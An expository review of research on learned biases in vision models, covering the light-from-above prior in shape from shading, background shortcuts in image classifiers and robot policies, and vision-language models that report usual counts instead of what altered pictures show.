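People quickly find a disc shaded from top to bottom among discs shaded the opposite way, even when there are many, but they take longer when the shading runs from left to right. The usual explanation is that people assume light comes from above. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Search Asymmetry*, looked for signs of the same assumption in how a model searches.

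Their model, eccNET, takes a picture of a target and a picture to search. It compares the target's features with those at each place, moves to the best match and, if that is wrong, tries the next best. The features come from VGG-16, a network trained to name objects in ImageNet, with more blurring farther from the current point, as in human peripheral vision. The researchers converted the number of steps to the target into a reaction time, allowing about 252 milliseconds a step plus 376 for pressing a key.

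Nobody trained eccNET to search, but like people it found targets faster when the shading was vertical. When the researchers trained the network on handwritten digits instead of photographs, this difference disappeared. When they trained it on ImageNet photographs turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that light from above came from the left, it was faster with horizontal shading, by about the same amount.

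That is good evidence that the training images determined the bias, but weaker evidence that the network learned anything about light. Turning a photograph also turns the sky, the ground and everything that stands on it. If photographs tend to be brighter at the top because the sky is there, a network could learn to distinguish top-bright from bottom-bright patches without representing bumps, dents or light sources. MotionNet's bias towards slow speeds also came from a regularity other than the obvious one.

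A step in the training could also have contributed. In *Supplementary Material for Visual Search Asymmetry*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues describe flipping the images horizontally and then rotating them. If the flips were random, as they are in standard VGG-16 training, the network saw left-bright and right-bright patches equally often, so training would have done little to teach it to tell them apart. After rotation, the same would be true of top-bright and bottom-bright patches. The search results would then reverse even if photographers had used no consistent lighting.

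Other changes to the training images gave mixed results. A fisheye distortion, which turns many straight lines into curves, reversed the model's preference in a search for curves among straight lines. Adding straight lines did not reverse it. Training on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, changed some of the search differences but not others.

The network trained on turned photographs reached 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72% for the standard VGG-16. The figure appears in an earlier version of the paper but not in the main text of the published one. In the earlier version, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) write that they used ImageNet's "original test set", but the appendix describes only the training, so it is unclear whether they turned the test photographs too. If they did, the figure shows that a network can learn to name objects in sideways photographs. If they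 didn't, a network trained only on sideways photographs named upright objects almost as well as the standard one, which would be surprising given how much accuracy vision-language models lose on upside-down pictures. In either case, the figure doesn't measure accuracy under changed light.

### Several shapes from one image

A cleaner test changes the light in the training scenes but keeps the objects the same. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) did this in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, using rendered objects and a network that computes shape.

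The basic ambiguity is easy to see in an equation. Let p and q be the slopes of a matte surface in the horizontal and vertical directions, ρ its reflectance, and (a, b, c) the direction of the light, with c pointing towards the viewer. Where light reaches the surface,

brightness = ρ(c − pa − qb) / √(1 + p² + q²)

Changing the signs of p and q turns a bump into a dent. Changing the signs of a and b as well moves the lamp to the opposite side. The products pa and qb then stay the same, and so does the brightness of every pixel.

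A network that must give a single answer handles an ambiguous image badly. Suppose a surface is equally likely to be a bump or a dent, and the slope at some point is +1 for a bump and −1 for a dent. The answer with the smallest average squared error is 0, a flat surface, which is wrong in both cases.

Han and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, the kind of network that many image generators use. For training, they start with the correct map x₀ of the directions in which a surface faces and mix it with random noise ω:

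x = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ω

Here α sets how much of the correct map remains. The network receives x and the grey image, and learns to estimate the noise. To recover shape from a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in 50 steps. For the same image, one starting pattern of noise can lead to a bump and another to a dent. The model therefore represents the possible readings as a distribution from which it can draw samples. If 30 of 100 samples are dents, the model gives that reading a probability of about 30%.

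The network processes only patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so neighbouring patches could end up with incompatible shapes. During sampling, the model adjusts the patches so that the surface continues smoothly across their edges, and repeats the process at several image sizes. It also makes the light direction roughly consistent across patches, without favouring light from above. The program estimates a light direction for each patch, sorts the estimates into two groups, and swaps bumps and dents in the smaller group's patches. For an image of four discs, this reduces the possible combinations of bumps and dents from 2⁴ = 16 to two, the same number most people see.

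Other networks gave one of the two interpretations of such images, or a nearly flat surface. Wonder3D and Marigold, both built from the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to give the interpretation that fits overhead light. On a picture of real bumps lit from below, both predicted dents, while the depth network Depth Anything correctly predicted bumps. But Depth Anything's success on this one image could come from a bias toward bumps as easily as from a better estimate of the light.

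Han and colleagues trained two versions of their model on the same shapes. In one version's training images, light came from above and below equally often, and in the other's it came from above 80% of the time. They then drew 50 samples from each version for an image that looks like a dent if the light comes from above. The first version gave a balanced mix of readings, and the second gave dents more often. Because only the lighting differed, this is more direct evidence that a network can learn a light-from-above prior than the turned photographs provide. However, the result comes from one test image, and the paper plots it without counting the samples, so it is unclear whether the model's bias matched the 80% in its training or exaggerated it.

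The training images were another source of bias, since everyday objects bulge outwards more than they cave in. To correct this in their main model, the researchers added a flipped copy of each training patch that lay inside an object. Without these copies, the samples were less varied, especially for circular shapes.

### Writing the prior down

SIRFS ("shape, illumination and reflectance from shading"), by Jonathan Barron and Jitendra Malik, is a hand-built method with explicit priors. It searches for a combination of shape, surface reflectance and light that is likely under those priors and would produce the image. It needs the object's outline and uses different lighting priors for natural and laboratory scenes. An engineer who knows that the light has changed can replace only the lighting prior, while a trained network usually needs new training images.

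Han and colleagues ran their model, SIRFS and others on photographs of seven matte objects, such as a toy frog, each lit from one direction. The table gives the median error in the direction of the surface, averaged here over the seven objects:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' model, without flipped copies | 13.5° |
| Wonder3D | 15.7° |
| Han and colleagues' model, with flipped copies | 16.3° |
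| A hand-built method that is given the light direction | 17.3° |
| SIRFS | 19.3° |

The comparison favours the diffusion models, including Wonder3D, because their errors are averages over the best five of 50 attempts, whereas SIRFS gives one answer. Of the two versions of the model by Han and colleagues, the one with a bias towards bumps had an average error almost three degrees lower on ordinary objects, but it was worse at representing both readings of ambiguous images. SIRFS also computed dents for the bumps lit from below.

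A trained network also did better in an earlier comparison, though by a smaller margin. In *Shape from Shading through Shape Evolution* (Yang and Deng, 2017), a program combined spheres, cylinders, cubes and cones into more complex shapes and kept those that most helped a network recover surface directions in ten real photographs. On ten other photographs of untextured objects, the network's average error was 23.3 degrees, compared with 26.2 for SIRFS. The network was within 30 degrees of the correct direction for 73.5% of pixels and SIRFS for 70.9%.

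The choice of training images mattered more than the use of a network. The same kind of network trained in the ordinary way on renders of about 51,300 ready-made 3D models had an error of 27.7 degrees, slightly worse than SIRFS. The photographs all came from one laboratory collection, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when the light differs from training.

### The lamp in the room

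People also interpret shading with a prior, but it is easier to override than a fixed rule would be. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, printed shaded discs on paper and asked people whether each was a bump or a cavity. He scored each answer as 1 if it fitted light from above and 0 if it fitted light from below:

| Light in the room | People | Average score |
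|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 5 | 1.00 |
| A lamp below the picture | 14 | 0.48 |
| A lamp below, hidden by a board | 9 | 0.35 |

The hidden lamp had at least as much influence as the visible one, so the effect didn't depend on light falling directly on the paper. The groups were small and individuals varied widely. Six of the 14 people in the second group and seven of the nine in the third mostly gave answers that fitted the actual lamp.

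"Above" can also mean different things. In an older study that Proulx describes, most children judged shading as if the light came from above relative to themselves, but a significant share judged it by the actual position of a covered lamp. Proulx also cites a 2004 study by Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst, which found that experience can change the prior that light comes from above.

In a kitchen lit by a lamp on the floor, knowing the lamp's position would help a person interpret the shading of real objects. It was irrelevant to Proulx's printed discs, because the artist's shading didn't depend on the lamp. An image network usually receives only the picture, so it can't mistakenly use the lamp's position to interpret the discs, but it also can't use a lamp outside the picture to interpret real objects.

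## What happens when objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings?

An object's surroundings are evidence of what it is. A dark blob on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat, so "car" is a good guess when the blob is hard to make out. But a network can also rely on this regularity to give the right answer without using the object at all.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. Guessing the animal from the background is then right for 950 of the 1,000 images. In a test set of 1,000 images, half of each animal stand on grass and half on sand, so the same guess is right for only 500. Suppose also that the animal is clearly visible in 800 images of each set. In the other 200, spread evenly over the backgrounds, it is too distant or hidden to be identified by its shape.

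| Rule | Right in training | Right in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Cow" on grass, "camel" on sand | 950 | 500 |
| Go by the animal, and guess if it is unclear | 900 | 900 |
| Go by the animal, and by the background if it is unclear | 990 | 900 |

Of the first two rules, training favours the one that uses the background, because it makes half as many errors. In the test, that rule does no better than chance, and its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it gets every cow on sand wrong. The third rule is the best in training and ties for best in the test, although its accuracy falls by nine points. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that using the background was a mistake. It would have been a mistake if most test cows had stood on sand and most camels on grass. If 95% of the backgrounds were misleading, the third rule would get 810 images right and the second would still get 900.

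Real photographs vary in how clear they are. If a cow stands on sand behind a fence, its visible parts might be ten times as likely to appear in a photograph of a cow as in one of a camel. In training, sand makes a camel 19 times as likely as a cow (475 to 25). If the visible parts and the sand are independent evidence, the odds of a cow are 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, so the best answer is "camel". In the test, sand is uninformative, so the probability of a cow is 10/11, or 91%.

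The background here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training images but does not make that answer correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, describes learning such cues as a general problem that occurs in animals as well as machines, and in language processing as well as vision.

### Wild animals at new locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. The top label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

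Beery and colleagues ran their main experiment on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Of 20 locations in the American Southwest, they used ten for training, nine for testing, and one for choosing when to stop training. They also tested on pictures from the ten training locations, taken on different days from the training pictures. The network, an Inception-v3 pretrained on ImageNet, sorted the pictures into 15 kinds of animal.

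| Input | Errors at training locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the pictures to the animal more than halved the errors at both familiar and new locations, but it did little to reduce the relative effect of moving to a new location. On the odds scale that Taori and colleagues used, the move divides the odds of a right answer by 3.0 for whole pictures and by 2.7 for cropped ones. The cropped pictures still contain a little background, and the locations also differ in lighting and camera type, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes with location, including the background.

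The mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably doesn't explain the loss. Splitting the data at a single date also made the test harder, even at the same location, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. Beery and colleagues therefore alternated training and test days.

### Cutting objects out and pasting them elsewhere

Experimenters can isolate the effect of the background by moving an object from one background to another. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random one. The same-class images serve as the control because they have the same traces of cutting and pasting. The background gap is the difference in accuracy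 between the two sets.

These are the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on images of the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

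Without the control, the first network would seem to lose 20 points to unfamiliar backgrounds, more than three times the actual gap. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on more images barely changed the gap, and training with finer categories reduced it by only 2.3 points.

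Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, classified 40–50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% by chance. Some of that accuracy may come from the size of the hole where the object had been, since a network trained only on objects without backgrounds classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, apparently by using this cue.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure is a good measure of how easily someone could fool the network on purpose, but a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody chooses backgrounds to cause errors.

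Training on randomly swapped backgrounds removed most of the dependence on background. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on objects with random backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that showed the object. It was less accurate on the original photographs, as one would expect, since backgrounds there help identify the object.

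### How unfamiliar is too unfamiliar?

A same-class background and a random one are only two points on a scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the whole scale. The final layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each category, and similar categories have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two categories, the distance between them is

D = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

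which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Bersch and colleagues rescaled and averaged this distance over ten ImageNet classifiers. They then removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from categories at every distance from the original.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest objects than for the nearest. The trend remained after controlling for object size, object position and visible seams.

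The trend depends on how distance is measured. Distances from a dictionary-like taxonomy of words, or from CLIP's representations of the category names, gave differently shaped curves. The steady decline therefore applies to categories that look different to a classifier, which need not be the ones a person would call unrelated. For some backgrounds, more often human environments, accuracy rose with distance, while natural scenes caused most of the losses. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes are more uniform and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

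The researchers also examined where errors arise inside one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which has a representation for each image patch and a separate summary that produces the answer. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary did not. The correct category was nearly always a close runner-up in these cases, ranking in the top five 98.7% of the time. A rule that sometimes promoted the runner-up when its supporting patches formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers tuned the rule on the same images. Most of the loss at large distances came from errors in which few patches indicated the correct object.

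### ObjectNet and the dispute over its scores

The photographs in ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, avoid the artificial look of pasted objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes how crowd workers used a phone app to photograph everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

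Critics objected that Barbu and colleagues gave the models the whole scene, although a photograph taken in someone's home often shows several things. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reported that accuracy rose by about 10% when the models received only a box around the intended object. A fuller analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), found a gain of 10–15% over the original paper's scores, and of 20–30% when the same code scored both the scenes and the boxes. For bananas, an extreme case, accuracy was 26.9% on the full image and 70.3% on the box.

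A substantial gap to ImageNet remained even with the boxes. Cropping removes competing objects, but it also makes the object larger and centres it, as in a typical ImageNet photograph, so the gain can't be credited entirely to fairer scoring. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the background, because ObjectNet changes the rotation and viewpoint at the same time.

### CLIP and animals in rarer places

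CLIP's training pictures were far more varied than ImageNet's and may have included cows on beaches. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP's accuracy still depends on the background, using a set of natural photographs they called CounterAnimal. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they picked the backgrounds on which one particular CLIP model was most and least accurate, and kept the animal if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. For example, they paired polar bears on snow with polar bears on grass. The test has 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs.

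All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison were less accurate on the harder group. These are four of them:

| CLIP model | Training images | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to pick the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
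| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |

The model used to pick the groups has the largest drop, as expected from selection. The other models played no part in choosing the photographs, so their drops are better evidence that CLIP models share a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers lost less than CLIP on this test and describe them as more robust to these cues. But a test built from one CLIP model's failures is bound to be harder for similar models, just as ImageNet-A is hardest for networks resembling the ResNet-50 used to select its images. *From What to How* (2025), which used a different set of misleading cues, found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers.

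It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. A bear on grass may be farther away than a bear on snow, or in a different posture. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. For two of the stronger CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without OCCAM, so the background can't be their only cause.

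Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at individual errors. Their method groups an image's patches into clusters, stops CLIP from using one cluster at a time, and measures how much the match with the predicted category weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that matter lie mainly on the background. On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones. About 6% and 7% of those errors were background-driven, or 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group, so they explain only about a tenth of the gap in error rates. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

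This probably understates the role of the background. When an animal's shape fits two species, the usual surroundings can help the model choose the right one. Without them, the model may choose the wrong species based on the animal's body, and the method attributes the error to the animal. In the case of the fenced-in cow, the background instead leads the model to the wrong answer, and only errors of this kind are likely to count as background-driven.

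Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which separates factors that ObjectNet mixes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in a few categories to more than 50 points in others. They ran no control edit, so the average includes any damage done by the editing model.

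They also changed the size, viewpoint and orientation of the objects in the edited pictures. Some of the 18 models they tested were these:

| Model | New background | New background, object rescaled | Background-driven share of errors, before and after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% → 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% → 30.2% |
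| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 36.4% | 20.3% → 39.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% → 30.4% |

SigLIP 2 is Google's successor to the SigLIP model that did well on the animal puzzles. It and the largest CLIP model were the most accurate on new backgrounds, but changing the object's size lowered their accuracy by more than 25 points and roughly doubled the share of their errors that came from the background. Changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy severely, but that share changed little for most models.

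### People use context too

People also rely on surroundings, so it seems unfair to call the same habit a defect in a network. Biologists who label camera-trap pictures often can't identify an animal from a single frame, so they flip through neighbouring frames to follow its movement. Neighbouring frames can help a network too. When Beery and colleagues classified each sequence by the frame with the highest confidence, the error rate on whole pictures from new locations fell from 41.0% to 34.5%.

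A fair comparison has to consider how much a viewer loses without context when the object is clear. In the example of cows and camels, the sensible rule loses nine points only because the animal is unclear in a fifth of the pictures. Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet images, and that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. They infer from how recognisable the objects are that their networks depend on backgrounds more than people do on these images, but they did not measure people's accuracy on the swapped pictures.

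Their experiment on training with random backgrounds also supports the inference. The resulting network's accuracy hardly depended on the background, so the pasted objects usually contained enough information to identify them. The ordinary network lost much more accuracy when backgrounds were swapped behind the same objects, and blurred or hidden objects can't explain that. In newer models, Bersch and colleagues found that placing the object on plain black, plain white or random noise lowered accuracy by about 12–16 points compared with the original photographs. Some of that drop comes from losing useful evidence, and some probably comes from how different an object on a black background is from the photographs used in training.

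### Robots in altered rooms

When a robot misinterprets a scene, it moves incorrectly. Many robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, are now vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks for testing them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Fei, Wang and colleagues, alters those tasks in seven ways, including the background, the lighting and the position of the camera.

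Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, compared their own method, DILL, with several existing policies. DILL first trains an encoder to give the same representation to a clip of a task when its viewpoint, background or image quality changes. The policy then learns to predict that representation for the near future and uses the prediction to choose its movements. None of the policies trained on the altered scenes. These are success rates for three of them:

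| Policy | Unaltered | Background | Lighting | Camera | Image noise | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 93.6% | 76.8% | 10.4% | 49.9% | 37.6 points |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 1.8% | 21.2% | 52.3 points |
| DILL | 81.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 12.5 points |

Camera changes and noise account for most of the average drops. A new background alone lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT by 1.7 points, UniVLA by 14.5 and DILL by 11.6. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded far more often than DILL, whose small average drop also started from a lower success rate.

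The comparison allowed only an outside camera. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, had a success rate of 56.4% under camera changes instead of 10.4%. Its average over the same four changes was 78.6%, above DILL's 69.1%. A newer policy, *ΔWAM* (2026), succeeded in 94.1% of tasks with altered backgrounds and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. Two other policies did better on backgrounds.

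A separate test by Kim and colleagues is better evidence of a shortcut. In simulation, they trained policies on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. A policy without DILL's extra training never completed the assigned task, and in 73% of attempts it carried out a task it had been trained on from that view instead. DILL completed the assigned task in 58% of attempts and carried out one from the other group in 5%.

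In a physical robot's training data, the target's colour was linked to the viewpoint. When these pairs were swapped for testing, the ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and DILL in 80.2%. On a separate set of tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded in 84.1% of trials and DILL in 88.9% when the scene was unchanged. Adding cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which the encoder had trained on, reduced those rates to 64.0% and 82.0%.

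## Do vision-language models report what an image shows or what is usual?

A dog with five legs is itself unusual, whereas a cow on a beach is an ordinary animal in an unusual place. The dog also breaks a much stronger pattern, because almost every dog in a model's training images and text has four legs. When someone asks a vision-language model how many legs this dog has, the model can base its answer on the picture, which shows five, or on the usual number for dogs, which is four.

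As with the cow on sand behind a fence, the best answer depends on how clear the picture is and how common each possibility is. If one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs and the rest show four, "five" is the best answer only when the legs' appearance is at least about 100,000 times as likely on a five-legged dog as on a four-legged one. A wrong "four" can therefore mean that the model's representation contains too little evidence about the legs, or that the evidence is there but the model gives it too little weight.

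### An extra leg or an extra stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested models on altered pictures of familiar things. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made a side view of each and then added one leg. The researchers kept the 91 animals whose legs were clear, 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They saved each picture at three sizes, for a total of 273 images.

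They also altered logos, flags, the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and game boards, usually by adding or removing one element. Two further sets contained optical illusions, some of them changed so that the well-known answer was wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. Five commercial models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) named the subjects of the unaltered pictures and gave their usual counts without a single mistake. These are their average results on the test itself:

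| Pictures | Right answers | Answers that match the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |
| Average | 17% | 76% |

The illusion questions were yes-or-no and covered both original and changed illusions, so the models' 51% accuracy on them is about what guessing would give. The models were right on 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the changed ones. Without the illusions, their average accuracy is 11%.

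People could usually count the altered animals' legs if they had enough time. In a test with 78 volunteers, those who had two seconds counted correctly on 94% of the altered animals, and those who saw each picture for a fifth of a second did so on 50%. The models did badly even with the original picture next to the altered one. Asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time.

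An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have learned them in training, but 56% of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Removing the background from all seven kinds of picture raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Models can use the surroundings as a shortcut here too, although removing the background from flags and boards also changed much of their design.

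Some of the errors probably have simpler causes. Car logos are small, birds' legs are thin, and a Go board has 19 lines in each direction, which is a lot to count.

### Small counts in matched pairs

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most counts small in *CounterCount* to separate the effect of expectations from difficulty in counting. They used Google's Nano Banana image generator to make ordinary pictures and an edited copy of each with a different number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. After checking each pair by hand, they had 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from mammals to logos. Fourteen models with openly available weights, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures.

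The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. If they had chosen at random among each question's three wrong options, a third of their errors would have been the usual count.

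The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy. Each is the majority answer of 25 annotators, and if each annotator had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The annotators had also passed an entry test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that unusual counts occurred, whereas the models had no such warning.

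Models failed to notice removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, such as a cat with three legs, and for 22–36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another reason may be that a photograph showing three of a cat's legs usually shows a cat whose fourth leg is out of view, whereas a second tail has no such ordinary explanation.

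Accuracy also varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for houses. A cottage with three chimneys is uncommon but real, while a four-legged spider contradicts nearly every example of a spider that a model has learned from.

Both pictures in a pair came from an image generator, so the drop isn't simply due to unfamiliar-looking images. The altered picture went through one more edit, though. The test also doesn't show how often models miscount in real photographs, such as those of dogs that have lost a leg.

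### Blue bananas and whales in fish tanks

The same problem occurs with properties other than number. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, made 300 pairs of generated pictures, a third of which concern counts, a third relations (a mouse hunting a cat) and a third attributes such as colour and material. These are some of the results on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Errors on altered pictures that give the usual answer |
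|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 89% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 96% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94% | 53% | 79% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on counting questions about ordinary pictures (80%) and altered ones (79%). This could mean that the strongest models were starting to overcome the problem, but hints in some of the questions could also explain it. One question asks what is unusual about the hands in a picture, and the researchers asked it about the ordinary version too, where nothing is unusual. A model that assumes something must be unusual will do better on altered pictures and worse on ordinary ones. Gemini's score on ordinary pictures fits this pattern, since it is lower than most of the other models' scores.

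Some questions also can't be answered from a picture, such as whether a piece of foam is light or dense. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise the test for including ambiguous images.

### Five attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried to find out why models fall back on the usual count by changing one thing at a time. The table shows the average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points, for multiple-choice questions:

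| Change | Models | Right answers | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general word ("animal") replaces the subject's name ("parrot") | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Everything except the counted parts is blurred | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| The question warns that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| The model reasons before it answers | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| The model gives more attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

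Alzahrani and colleagues conclude from the first result that the expectation comes from the visual side of the model and not from language. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a model that recognises a parrot from the picture, without reading the word "parrot", may still have learned from text that parrots have two legs. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, naming the subject did lower accuracy for chess pieces, from an average of 27% to 9% across two models.

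Blurring was meant to make the subject harder to recognise while keeping its ears or wheels countable. It may also have shown where to look, because only a few relevant patches stayed sharp. The warning helped models but not people, whose accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.8%. People had little room to improve, and they had already seen altered pictures in their entry test.

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer sets how much each image patch contributes to its next computation. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, the counted parts received 35% more attention than when it answered wrongly, and for Gemma-3-4B the difference was 20%. That is only a correlation, so the researchers also raised the attention directly. If the counted parts have a share s of the attention and their weight is multiplied by α, the new share is

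αs / (αs + 1 − s)

With s = 5% and α = 3, the share rises to about 14%. The researchers made this change in the 5–10% of attention heads (parallel units with their own weights) that already focused most on those parts. For some models, they also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

The gain of 3.3 points is an upper bound, because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the open models, gained only 0.9 points. Attending to the right place isn't enough either. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "4" when counting the rings of an Audi logo with five circles, even though its last layer attended strongly to all five.

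### Encoding the evidence and using it

None of these changes gives the model new information about the parts it has to count. Blurring removes information, the warning applies to pictures in general, and extra attention only reweights patches the model already has. If accuracy rises anyway, the representation must have contained some evidence that the model wasn't using. The table also fits this explanation. With the blur or the warning, usual-count answers fell by 4.8 points and correct answers rose by 4.3, so almost all of the net change was toward the correct count.

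However, each change closes only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. The rest of the gap could remain because these methods fail to bring out evidence in the representation, or because the representation never contained that evidence.

Vo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, represents the number of legs on an animal in a picture. They used a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of a network's representation, and about 6,600 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. The probe distinguished four legs from five 95.3% of the time when it read the output of the image network, and 89.1% of the time when it read the last layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision-S itself was right 49.7% of the time, which is chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every animal.

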